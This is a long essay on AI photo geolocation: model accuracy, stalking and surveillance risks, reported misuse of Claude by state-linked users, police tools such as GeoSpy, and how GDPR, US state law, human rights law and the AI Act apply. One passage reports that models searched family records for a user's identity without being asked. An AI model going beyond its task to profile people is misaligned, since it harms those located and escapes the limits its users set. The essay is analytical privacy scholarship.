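| --- | --- | --- |
| Named places, such as halls of residence, venues or streets | 95 | 5.6% |
| Dialect, slang, local media, transit lines, sports teams | 17 | 1.0% |
| Mostly luck | 23 | 1.4% |

A patient reader could have found many of the users who named places. The 17 are more unsettling, since few people would expect slang or a favourite team to reveal where they live. But they make up only one user in a hundred, and a stalker using a single model would probably find fewer. Most of the lucky guesses came when a model named a city centre and the user happened to live nearby. The same tendency to name city centres can create a false cluster from photos.

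Text was better for finding the city than the street. Mythos Preview's median error was 20.1 km for tweets and 37.0 km for photos, although the photos came from all over the world and the tweets leaned heavily towards New York. Combining posts with a photo could work better than using either alone, because the posts could identify the city and the photo the street, but Anthropic didn't test this.

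The models also tried to identify users in order to locate them, without being told to. One user's memorial post included a grandmother's surname. Two models searched for the surname, at least one of them in family records, and found the right metropolitan area but missed the home by 87 to 95 km. Anthropic suspects that models would do better with unrestricted search if they could identify people and build up a file on them over several rounds.

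From these results, Anthropic argues more generally that what protects most people from being found is "not secrecy so much as cost". The information is already online or for sale, but skilled analysts who could piece it together are scarce and expensive. If a model can do their work in minutes for a few dollars, people lose that protection even though nobody has leaked anything new.

This is a good argument about searches that cover many people. If an analyst needs an hour per photo, 300 photos take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. At the 17 cents per photo that Shi and colleagues report, a model can process them for about $52. Few people would spend seven weeks on a stranger out of idle curiosity, but someone might spend $52, or go through twenty strangers' accounts and pick the person who is easiest to find.

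The argument is weaker for a stalker fixated on one person. Such a stalker is willing to spend hours searching, and if the address is on a people-search site, finding it already cost less than a dollar. AI photo geolocation helps most when cheap methods fail, for example when the victim posts under a pseudonym, has just moved, has removed the address from those sites, or lives in a country without them.

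### Who is most exposed

Those conditions apply to many survivors of domestic abuse. They may have moved so that one person can't find them, and that person knows their habits, friends and furniture. A photo taken from the balcony of a new flat, even one posted by a friend, can reveal where they now live. If the photo shows a refuge, it also exposes everyone else who lives there.

For LGBTQ people, the danger is often that someone will connect two facts that may be harmless separately. A gay man who isn't out to his colleagues may use a dating profile without his name. If a photo on the profile places him outside his own building, a neighbour or relative could work out that the profile is his. In places where being outed leads to arrest or violence, that discovery is enough to put him in danger.

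Women who face online abuse may be targeted by many people, and once someone publishes an inferred address, even those who can't use a geolocation tool can act on it. Abusers already turn ordinary pictures against the women in them. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how, in January 2026, users found that the chatbot Grok would make sexualised images of real people from photos posted online. This is another analogy, since no one had to know where the photos were taken, but it shows that a woman can't judge the risk of a picture only by what she meant it to show.

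None of the accuracy tests measures how well models locate photos posted by these groups. Treating them as the most exposed still seems justified because of how much one correct guess could harm them.

The usual advice is to share less. Komando recommends keeping profiles private, leaving off location tags, and posting from the gym or coffee shop only after leaving. Waiting to post helps against someone who might turn up within the hour, but a picture of the front garden can reveal where a person lives no matter when it is posted.

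Sharing less can also harm people. A survivor who stops posting may lose touch with the friends who helped them leave, and a journalist or a small trader may lose work. Some people will share less because of a capability that works on a minority of photos, while others who haven't heard of it will carry on as before, so those who censor themselves may not be the ones in most danger. We have no good estimate of how many people censor themselves.

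### The wrong address

A wrong guess may protect the person in the photo, but it puts someone else at risk. Even a guess within 1 km of the right location will usually identify a stranger's home. A stalker who believes the guess may watch that home. If someone posts it online as the home of a hated public figure, the people who live there may receive threats meant for that figure.

People living at a wrongly identified address would have little warning and few defences. They posted no photo, so they have none to delete, and they may not know whose home theirs has been mistaken for. Corrections also tend to reach fewer people than the original accusation. A user who asks a model for "the exact address" will often get one, along with a fluent list of reasons, and Talreja and colleagues found that those reasons may include signs that aren't in the picture.

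## Use by governments, armed forces and companies

A police force or an intelligence service may hold millions of photos of people it knows nothing about, whereas a stalker usually has one target and a handful of photos. The agency can run a geolocation model on all of its photos, check the estimated locations against phone records or a register of addresses, and send officers to a person's home.

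A large collection also changes what an error rate means in practice. Suppose a security service wants to know who attended a banned protest in a city square, and has one recent photo from each of a million people. Its model links 90% of those who attended to the square, and wrongly links 1% of everyone else. The share of flagged people who really attended is

P = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of the people searched who attended, s is the share of attenders whom the model flags, and f is the share of non-attenders whom it flags. The same invented model gives very different results for a whole city and for a short list of suspects:

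| People searched | Attended | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 residents | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100 suspected organisers | 50 | 45 | 0.5 | 99% |

The citywide search produces a list of 10,890 names that includes 900 protesters. That list would be useless to a government that worries about wrongful arrests, but it may satisfy one that doesn't.

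Other records can shorten the list. If the service also has phone data with the same two error rates, and keeps only the people whom both sources flag, 89% of them attended the protest. This assumes the two sources make independent errors, which they often won't. Someone who lives on the square will turn up in both, even if they stayed home during the protest.

### Protesters

Privacy International warns that authoritarian governments could identify protesters by locating their photos. Some of the best evidence on what such governments do with AI is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes what state-linked users and others asked its model Claude to do between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of its surveillance cases involve working out where people are. In none of them does Anthropic report that anyone inferred a location from the contents of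 a photo, so this use is still foreseen rather than documented. (Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and a government could run an open-weight model without any outsider knowing.)

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each poster's location, demographic group and political leanings, with confidence ratings. The platform sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of the government. The project was a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had reached later stages, such as infiltrating private chat groups.

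A local state security bureau in China asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Organisers normally publish these details, so finding them doesn't require analysing photos. An operation against Uyghurs in Syria is closer to what Privacy International fears. A user aligned with the Chinese government had Claude geolocate specific individuals and find Uyghur businesses. The operation drew on more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. People post many pictures on these services, but Anthropic mentions only "chatter", so the locations may have come entirely from text.

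The Iranian cases show what an organisation can do with a location once it has one. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies fed information into a shared system called Arman. A person's file there held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labelled "action". One of the units used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. An inferred location would fit easily into such a file, and an official who opened the file a year later might not be able to tell that the location was a guess.

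Governments may also have little use for photos when they control the phone network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service and keeps watch lists tied to particular areas. A phone reveals its location all day, so photos should matter mainly when the government can't use the phone to locate its owner, for example because the owner lives in exile or left it at home before a march. People abroad were among the targets in most of Anthropic's surveillance cases, so the risk to exiles is realistic.

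In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has bought access to a social media monitoring platform that can at least handle images in bulk. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports a five-year, $5.7 million contract for the platform, which is made by Zignal Labs. The Verge's *ICE is building a social media panopticon* reports that a company pamphlet advertises the platform's ability to capture "geolocated images and videos", which could just mean images with geotags. The pamphlet is sales material, and there is no public evidence that ICE has used the platform to infer where a photo was taken.

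The costs also suggest which methods are practical for locating photos in bulk. RSN, which republished the article, gives the pamphlet's figure of more than 8 billion posts a day. If one post in ten had a photo, locating them all at GeoTrace's price of 17 cents each would cost about $136 million a day, while ICE's contract works out at about $3,100 a day. A fast system such as Pinpoint, which takes 0.098 seconds per photo, could process each day's photos on about 900 graphics cards. Any company that locates photos on this scale almost certainly uses quick methods, and accepts their errors, for at least the first pass.

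### Police work

The evidence of use by police is much better. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* draws on internal emails confirming that the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office bought access to GeoSpy, the tool that Graylark closed to the public after some users asked for help with stalking. An email from Miami-Dade describes a pilot in its Cyber Crimes Bureau and says that early testing "shows promise for developing investigative leads". This does not prove that either agency has found anyone with the tool.

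The terms of sale suggest use in individual cases rather than mass surveillance. *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (Cox, 2025) quotes an October 2024 email in which an official from the Los Angeles robbery and homicide division asked for a single licence for their own use. Graylark charged $5,000 a year for 350 searches, or about one search a day at $14 each. That is some 80 times what GeoTrace costs per photo. A detective can easily justify $14 for one important picture, but that price makes it too expensive to go through a city's Instagram accounts. Graylark could change the price at any time.

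Graylark claims one success, in which an unnamed metropolitan police department used GeoSpy to locate a fugitive from an Instagram photo of his car, taken in a new development with virtually no public map data. The department reportedly had a location in 20 minutes and then made an arrest. This may well be true, but nobody can check it without the department's name. It would also be useful to know how a tool trained on existing images located a street that barely appeared on public maps.

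The company also advertises "up to meter level accuracy", a claim that one very accurate guess would justify. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tried GeoSpy and told Cox that it was not very accurate and could lead to false accusations. *AI powered geolocation tool faces backlash over stalking risks*, an online account of 404 Media's own test, reports that GeoSpy placed a photo of a protest in Mexico City within blocks of where it was taken but misplaced one of the Los Angeles fires. These were a few informal trials of early versions, and Graylark has since changed the product considerably.

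The newer version, Raven, matches an interior photo to a home by picking out distinctive details in the room and searching online listings for the same property, even if the listing uses different pictures, according to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026). In a demonstration, Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, searched a region using only a photo of a washing machine and dryer. The method appears to work only for certain properties, presumably those with pictures on sites such as Airbnb, Vrbo and Zillow. But a tenant may not know that a previous owner's estate agent photographed every room. Airbnb told reporters that it tries to limit automated collection of its data and was reviewing the case, and Zillow said its terms forbid scraping.

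Graylark's marketing has also touched on immigration. In August 2025 Heinen posted a video that began with a tweet blaming a murder in Los Angeles on two "illegal immigrants" and on sanctuary cities, where local police may not help with federal immigration enforcement. In the video, a GeoSpy user cropped a house from the background of doorbell camera footage and got its address within seconds. Police would already have known where the murder took place, so the video is better evidence of which customers Graylark hoped to attract than of any use in immigration cases.

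### Military targeting

Armed forces describe an attack as a chain of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing a target means locating it in place and time precisely enough to act on. Anthropic tested its models on 6,000 Flickr photos because, it writes, analysts regularly use images for this step. But a capability test doesn't show that any army uses a chatbot this way. Anthropic also concedes that its tests mostly resemble a search for people in large cities, and don't clearly cover locating something on a battlefield precisely and in near real time.

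The closest documented case is an Iran-linked user who had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, though the user did not locate anything from what photos showed. The material included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers, scripts for querying satellite imagery, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. It also included a roster of US personnel, with names taken from the captions of public military photographs.

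Zignal's sales pamphlet describes analysing a Telegram video that showed the location of an ongoing operation in Gaza, according to The Verge. Jacobin reports that the Israeli military and the Pentagon both use the platform. Neither fact shows that a model worked out the location from the scenery, or that anyone fired based on that location.

Photos are also a poor way to follow anything that moves. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers 37 km in an hour, so even if a model perfectly located the ship from an hour-old photo, it could now be anywhere in about 4,300 square kilometres of sea. Photo geolocation is much better suited to barracks, depots and radar sites, which stay in place long enough for someone to confirm the guess with a satellite image or a drone.

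### Advertising

Advertising has the weakest evidence of the four and is only a foreseen use. Privacy International points to Meta's announcement in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with its AI products to personalise advertising, but admits that the announcement focused on text and voice. The announcement shows that a very large advertising company is willing to use what people tell a chatbot, which is reason enough to ask about photos. It doesn't show that Meta or anyone else infers locations from users' pictures to sell advertising.

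One reason may be that advertisers have easier sources. Phone apps and advertising networks already collect so much location data that governments buy tools built on it. In April 2026, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described one such tool, Penlink's Webloc, which uses advertising data to monitor hundreds of millions of people around the world. Guessing a location from a holiday photo adds little to what this data shows about where someone is now, but it could show where they went three years ago or reveal a location they had refused to share with an app.

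An advertiser can also tolerate wrong guesses. If it mistakes Porto for Lisbon and shows someone an ad for a restaurant in the wrong city, it wastes a fraction of a cent.

### Uneven accuracy and uneven attention

Police and armed forces can't be relaxed about errors, which will affect some people more than others. Privacy International describes three patterns of bias: models work better in places that people photograph often, they work worse in regions with few images, and the authorities are likely to use them most on communities they already watch heavily.

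*Where on Earth?* reports a regional gap in accuracy of up to 42.7%. If a model placed 20% of photos correctly in a weak region, it would place up to 28.5% correctly in a strong one. A protester in Paris may therefore be easier to find than one in a small town in Chad, but the one in Chad is more likely to be placed in the wrong town. Better coverage reduces false leads but also makes surveillance more effective, so it isn't clear which protester is better off.

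Graylark advertises geolocation models for a customer's own "city or country", and one of its videos showed a menu that included Las Vegas, Memphis and Miami-Dade. If police buy the technology this way, local accuracy could come to depend on which police forces have the money, as well as on where tourists take photos.

The third pattern would persist even if a model worked equally well everywhere. Take two districts with 100 offenders each, all of whom post photos. The police run the photos of 80 offenders in the first district and 20 in the second. These invented figures assume that every successful location produces one correct lead:

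| Share of photos located | Leads in the first district | Leads in the second district | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The better model makes no false accusations here, and the victims in the 40 extra solved cases benefit from it. But the first district has 30 more leads than the second for the same amount of crime. If the police use these figures to decide where to look next year, they will look even harder at the first district, and the data will seem to justify it. Better accuracy can't correct this, because the inequality comes from the choice of whose photos to search.

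False leads are the other problem, and how much error is tolerable depends on how the guess is used. A guess within 1 km is excellent for finding a city. But a circle with that radius might contain about 31,000 people, or more than 12,000 homes at 2.5 people per home, and a raid targets only one. Even if a model identified the right house 95% of the time, one raid in twenty would be on the wrong home, and the models in the accuracy tests are far less accurate than that.

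A strike leaves even less room for error. A weapon that destroys everything within 50 metres covers one part in 400 of a circle with a 1 km radius. Someone who knew only that the target was somewhere in that circle, and fired at its centre, would usually miss the target and hit whoever lived there.

### The case for police use

Investigators may have only a photo of a trafficked child in a hotel room, with no name, geotag or willing witness. The child would presumably want to be found. Heinen makes this argument for Raven, since traffickers use short-term rentals. He has a product to sell, but he is right that a match for an unidentified room could give investigators "a location lead they can verify and pursue".

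The argument holds because a false lead in such a case can do little harm. An officer can phone a hotel or compare the wallpaper with the pictures in the listing, so a wrong guess may waste only an hour, while missing a correct one may mean months of abuse for the child. The case for locating suspects is weaker, because a wrong guess can put an innocent person under suspicion, but it is still reasonable for a serious crime with few other clues.

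It is important that investigators treat an AI's guess at a photo's location as a lead. Homeland Security Investigations, part of ICE, already treats face recognition matches this way and never uses them as the sole basis for enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial biometrics use boosts investigative capabilities*. Its agents may use only approved services, must note the confidence score of each match, and have to pursue other lines of inquiry and record them. These rules could apply to photo geolocation with very little change.

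Checking a place may be easier than checking a face. GeoSpy displays Google Street View next to the address it proposes, so an officer can see whether the windows and roof match. Postma and Ramalho want a human check for the same reason. This check works less well for interiors, which the officer can't see without a property listing or a warrant, and it doesn't help if an officer in a hurry accepts the address without comparing the images.

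Rules meant for honest officers don't address deliberate misuse. TechSpot notes that dozens of police officers have been accused of using licence plate readers to stalk women, and a tool that finds homes from photos could be used for the same purpose. Quintin asks for community oversight, transparency and accountability for misuse if the police are going to have GeoSpy at all. At a minimum, that would mean recording every search and having someone outside the unit review the records.

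Building the rules into the software isn't enough either. In Mali, the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the component of Lakana 360 that writes a dossier on any phone number, and left the control off by default. Heinen doesn't think the rules are a vendor's responsibility. "It's not my job to play the ethics game," he told the publication Indicator, adding that elected officials would eventually figure it out.

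## Inferred location in data protection and AI law

Privacy International argues that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, applies to locating photos, although the regulation doesn't mention the practice. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, and a location inferred from a photo can relate to such a person. When it does, whoever produces it needs a lawful basis, must be open about it, and may use the result only for a limited purpose. The UK kept almost the same text in its own UK GDPR after leaving the EU, so the argument also applies there.

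The argument is mostly right for companies and public bodies, but it is much weaker for a private individual using a chatbot, whom the couple in Lisbon may have most reason to fear.

### When a location relates to a person

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and lists location data among the things that can identify someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads "relating to" broadly. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam script, it held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person.

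The same photo can therefore give different results:

| Photo | Who locates it, and why | Is the location personal data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty moor, photographer unknown | A geologist, to map erosion | No |
| The same moor, posted by a named employee on sick leave | Her employer, to check up on her | Yes |
| House front | A historian, to study building styles | Probably not |
| The same house front | A debt collector, to find the occupant | Yes |

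The coordinates of the moor are the same in both cases, but the employer wants them in order to learn something about the employee. European regulators used similar reasoning in a 2007 opinion. They wrote that a house's value is not personal data when it only illustrates local prices, but can become personal data when it determines the owner's tax.

The answer in the historian's case is only "probably not" because a house front is so easy to link to a person. For a few pounds, anyone can buy the registered owner's name for most homes in England and Wales from the Land Registry. Before Google launched Street View in Germany in 2010, about 244,000 households asked it to blur their homes. By contrast, a guess accurate only to within 1 km doesn't identify anyone unless the person using it has other information.

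Privacy International gives the example of a blogger who photographs a sunset from her balcony. The picture shows no person or house, but readers know whose blog it is, and she took the picture at home. A model that works out the camera's position therefore comes close to finding her address. The example shows that nobody can tell from the picture alone whether its location will be personal data.

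Identifiability also changes with technology. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, courts should consider every means reasonably likely to be used to identify a person, taking into account the cost, the time needed and the technology available. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the Court excluded identification that would take a disproportionate effort. If a model can now cheaply find an unremarkable house from one picture, the effort is no longer disproportionate, and an old photo may have become personal data.

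### Identifiable to whom

A chatbot company could object that it doesn't know whose balcony a photo shows. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, bears directly on this objection. The case began after the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments. The Board replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

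The Court held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte could not find out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the duty to inform people is part of their relationship with the organisation that collected their data. The board therefore had to judge identifiability from its own point of view at the time of collection, and to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters.

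An insurer might collect photos from its customers' public accounts, remove the names, and send the pictures to a geolocation company. On this reasoning, the insurer must tell its customers, even though the geolocation company sees only pictures. The geolocation company has a better defence, but a weak one if it returns exact addresses. A chatbot provider's position depends on what the user tells it. For example, a user who types "where does my ex live?" above a picture and gives the ex's name has told the provider who the picture is about.

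The Court also held that a personal opinion is so closely linked to its author that it relates to the author without any further test. This is of limited help to Privacy International, because a model's guess about the blogger isn't her opinion. Anyone relying on the GDPR still has to show that the guess is linked to her by its content, purpose or effect.

The Court was interpreting the regulation that covers the EU's own institutions, but its definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

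### Wrong guesses

If the model places the blogger's balcony two streets away, the result is still personal data about her. According to Mondaq's summary of *EDPS v SRB*, the term covers opinions as well as facts, and under the regulators' 2007 opinion, the information need not be true. Otherwise people would have no right to correct false information about themselves.

The guess may also be personal data about whoever lives at the wrong address. Its content concerns the blogger, but it could lead a stranger to the residents' door, and under *Nowak* information can be personal data about someone because of its effect on them. The residents could make this argument only if they found out about the guess.

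The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but this requirement doesn't ban guessing. Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises organisations to record AI inferences as statistically informed guesses rather than facts.

### What the person locating the photo must do

A lawful basis is easier to find than Privacy International's argument may suggest, because consent is only one of six. An organisation can also rely on a legitimate interest if locating the photo is necessary for that interest and the person's rights don't outweigh it. A charity looking for a missing hiker would easily meet this test. An advertiser that works out where people live from their holiday pictures would probably fail it, because people wouldn't expect this use and the benefit to the advertiser is small. Journalists have broad exemptions, and police in the EU and the UK follow separate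 data protection rules for law enforcement.

A legitimate interest alone does not justify inferring a location that reveals sensitive information about someone. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, which the GDPR specially protects. A model that places someone in a gay bar, a mosque or an abortion clinic may reveal something equally sensitive.

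Transparency is harder to achieve. An organisation that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month. It can skip this if informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a company that locates millions of strangers' photos will surely argue that the effort would be disproportionate. This has the perverse result that the company is least likely to inform the people who have the least chance of finding out on their own.

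### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the relative approach to the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The preamble, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), described the amendments as a clarification that kept "the same level of data protection". Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. His reading is the better one for photos, because the change would have let a geolocation company treat unlabelled pictures as outside the law even when it knew its customers would match them to names.

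The member states didn't accept the change. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported in February 2026 that a leaked draft had removed it. In October the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the present definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft report that would strengthen privacy protections. As of early December 2026, the GDPR's definition is unchanged.

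Another part of the October text may matter more. The campaign group noyb objects to an article under which companies would generally have a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI", though people could still object in specific cases. noyb calls this "digital expropriation", a campaign phrase, while White describes the same changes more mildly as clarifications with safeguards. If noyb reads the article correctly, a geolocation company would generally have the lawful basis that it now has to justify. An inferred location would still be personal data, but that status would protect the blogger much less.

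### A private person with a chatbot

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so someone who asks a chatbot where a friend took a holiday photo needs neither a lawful basis nor a privacy notice.

The household exemption does not cover publishing information to an indefinite number of people. The Court held this in *Lindqvist* (2003), where a Swedish church volunteer had written about her colleagues on a public web page. A user who posts an inferred address online is therefore outside the exemption. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had mounted a camera on his house after repeated attacks on it, and the camera also covered the street and the entrance to the house opposite. The Court refused him the exemption because the filming was directed outwards from his private setting, even though he was protecting his family.

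A stalker who locates a woman's flat and tells nobody falls between these cases. He publishes nothing and has no commercial aim, which favours applying the exemption. But his search is directed at someone else's private life, and it would be odd if the law treated him more leniently than the man in *Ryneš*, who was protecting his windows. *Ryneš* concerned continuous recording of a public space, however, and neither ruling settles whether asking a chatbot a single question is comparable.

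Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to organisations that supply the means for personal or household processing. If the stalker uses ChatGPT, OpenAI has duties even if he has none. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, nobody else handles the picture, and the GDPR may apply to no one.

Criminal law can still apply to someone who uses a photo to find where a person lives. Stalking is a crime in the UK, and a 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise cyberstalking by June 2027. The EU offence involves repeated or continuous surveillance likely to cause serious harm, so finding an address once might not qualify. These laws are also mostly enforced after the victim has noticed something.

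### Two American definitions

In the United States, California and Virginia both give extra protection to precise location data. Their definitions look similar but differ when applied to a picture.

| | California | Virginia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | "derived from a device" | "derived from technology" |
| Link to a person | "used or intended to be used to locate a consumer" | "directly identifies the specific location" of a person |
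| Radius | 1,850 feet (564 m) | 1,750 feet (533 m) |

A phone is a device, so California's wording could cover a photo taken with one if a business tries to locate someone with it, though legislators were more likely thinking of GPS and similar signals. Virginia's "technology" fits a vision-language model better, but "directly" poorly describes a guess based on paving stones. Neither text clearly includes or excludes inference from a picture.

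The California and Virginia laws also treat mistakes differently. In California, the intention to locate someone can be enough, so a wrong guess may count. Virginia requires "precision and accuracy" within a set radius. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within that radius for at most a fifth of Luo and colleagues' photos, so most of its guesses would have fallen outside Virginia's definition. To tell whether Virginia's rule applied to a guess, a company would have to know where the photo was taken, which is the information it was using the model to find.

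Both laws cover only businesses above certain thresholds, so they don't apply to a private stalker. Both also exclude information that people have lawfully made public, which may include a photo posted on a public account. That exclusion may not cover the location inferred from the photo, since the blogger never published it. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company's inferences about a consumer can be personal information even when they draw on public sources. This supports the blogger, but the opinion concerned a consumer's right to see such inferences, not a ban on making them.

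American proposals tend to address location data from apps rather than photos. In *It Is Time to Ban Sale of Precise Geolocation*, Uren responds to Citizen Lab's work on Webloc by calling for the United States to restrict the collection and sale of location data. A ban on selling app data would help many people, but a company that infers locations from photos doesn't need to buy that data.

### Public pictures and human rights

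Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, also applies when a government works out where a photo was taken. Privacy International relies on European Court of Human Rights rulings that people don't lose their privacy by being visible in public.

In *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003), a council's security camera filmed a man carrying a knife shortly after he tried to kill himself. He didn't object to the camera, but the council gave the footage to the media without properly hiding his face. The Court found a violation because far more people saw him than he could have foreseen. In *Perry v United Kingdom* (2003), police adjusted a camera at a police station to get a clear picture of a robbery suspect who had avoided identity parades, then showed the footage to witnesses. He knew the station had cameras, but the police went beyond their normal use.

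Both rulings fit the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. The blogger shared a sunset photo with her readers, and a police file on her address would follow quite different norms. The rulings aren't a perfect match for her case, though, because the authorities made those recordings themselves, whereas she chose to publish her photo.

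A Home Office unit had gathered material Salman Butt had published online, and the government named him as an extremist speaker. The Court of Appeal held in 2019 that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in what he had published. His case against the UK was pending at the European Court of Human Rights when Privacy International's report appeared. A win for Butt would considerably strengthen the argument about photos, but a loss wouldn't necessarily defeat it, because he intended people to read his views, while the blogger didn't intend to reveal her address.

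The technology in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023) is closer to photo geolocation. Police found pictures of a lone protester on Telegram, apparently identified him with face recognition, and used it again to find him in the Moscow metro. The Court found violations of his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. The case involved a peaceful protest and a minor offence, so the judgment doesn't rule out using similar tools to find a murderer.

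The Convention binds states, but it also requires them to protect people from one another. In *Volodina v Russia (No. 2)* (2021), a woman's former partner had published intimate photos of her and put a GPS tracker in her handbag, and the authorities failed to investigate properly. A government that ignored a stalker because he had located his victim from a photo instead of with a tracker would have trouble arguing that her case was different.

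### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet and built a search engine for police. The ICO fined it about £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In 2025, more than three years after the fine, the Upper Tribunal held that the UK's data protection rules did apply to the company, since its service was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal.

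Privacy International, which intervened in that appeal, can reasonably expect the same reasoning to apply to a foreign company that geolocates British residents' photos for police. It is less clear that such a company would break the rules, because an index of streets and washing machines mostly identifies places, whereas Clearview converts faces into biometric data, which the GDPR specially protects.

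The case also shows how hard it is to enforce data protection law against a foreign company. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but they have struggled to make it pay or change its practices. Regulators can more easily act against Clearview's customers in their own countries. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully, and the police could not claim to be outside its jurisdiction.

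### Whether the AI Act treats photo location as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which must have documentation, logs, human oversight and stated accuracy levels. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which these duties apply to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing and border control. AI built into regulated products follows on 2 August 2028. The delay comes from an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. (That law is the Digital Omnibus on AI, separate from the unfinished GDPR proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus.)

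Annex III doesn't mention photo geolocation. The Act classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider intends, so a chatbot isn't high-risk just because it can identify the street in a photo, though a tool intended for police might be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give several examples relevant to photos, but they don't settle whether photo geolocation is high-risk.

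Number-plate readers are the closest comparison to photo geolocation tools. The European Commission places them outside the high-risk category because they focus on vehicles rather than people, though it warns that later use of the data could reconstruct someone's travel patterns. By analogy, a tool that estimates where a photo was taken would also fall outside that category, because it focuses on a place.

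The profiling of individuals during criminal investigations, however, is high-risk. GeoAI and the Law Newsletter, edited by the lawyer Kevin Pomfret, notes that profiling includes evaluating a person's "location or movements". Read literally, that could cover working out where a single suspect took a selfie. The number-plate example suggests a narrower reading, since a plate also shows where somebody's car is.

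The most defensible distinction is between locating one photo and locating many. A detective who locates one picture of a hotel room is probably not using a high-risk system. A system that uses everything in a suspect's account to work out where they live, work and pray is profiling them, and should count as high-risk. Two other uses might also qualify, because Annex III lists both evaluating the reliability of evidence and detecting or identifying people in border control. The first could cover a tool that checks whether a witness's video was filmed where the witness says, and the second a tool that border guards use to find or identify people.

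If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything, the draft guidelines treat high-risk uses as part of its purpose unless the provider excludes them clearly and consistently in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service alone is not enough to avoid the high-risk category. Graylark would have trouble denying that GeoSpy is for police. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, so the Court of Justice may eventually interpret the law differently.

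The Act does not cover some of the worst uses. It exempts military and national security systems, including those used for targeting or by intelligence services, and places no duties on people who use AI for purely private purposes. It bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, but has no equivalent ban for photos of streets and homes.

### Who answers for an open-weight model

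Privacy International argues that open-weight models create an accountability gap. One company trains the model, someone else gives it extra training on street photos, a third party puts it into a product, and a fourth uses the product to find somebody. Each can point to the others. But their duties are not equally vague:

| | Data protection law | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original developer | Responsible for personal data used in training, but generally not for photos that others run on their own machines | Duties for general-purpose models, lighter for most open-source ones |
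| Fine-tuner | Responsible for personal data in its own training photos | Usually no duties as a model provider |
| Company or police force using it | Responsible for each location that is personal data | Duties if the use is high-risk |
| Private user | Often exempt | Exempt |

The fine-tuner has the most freedom. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (the small units in which it processes text and images) takes roughly 6ND operations. If N stays the same, the ratio is

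6ND₁ / 6ND₀ = D₁ / D₀

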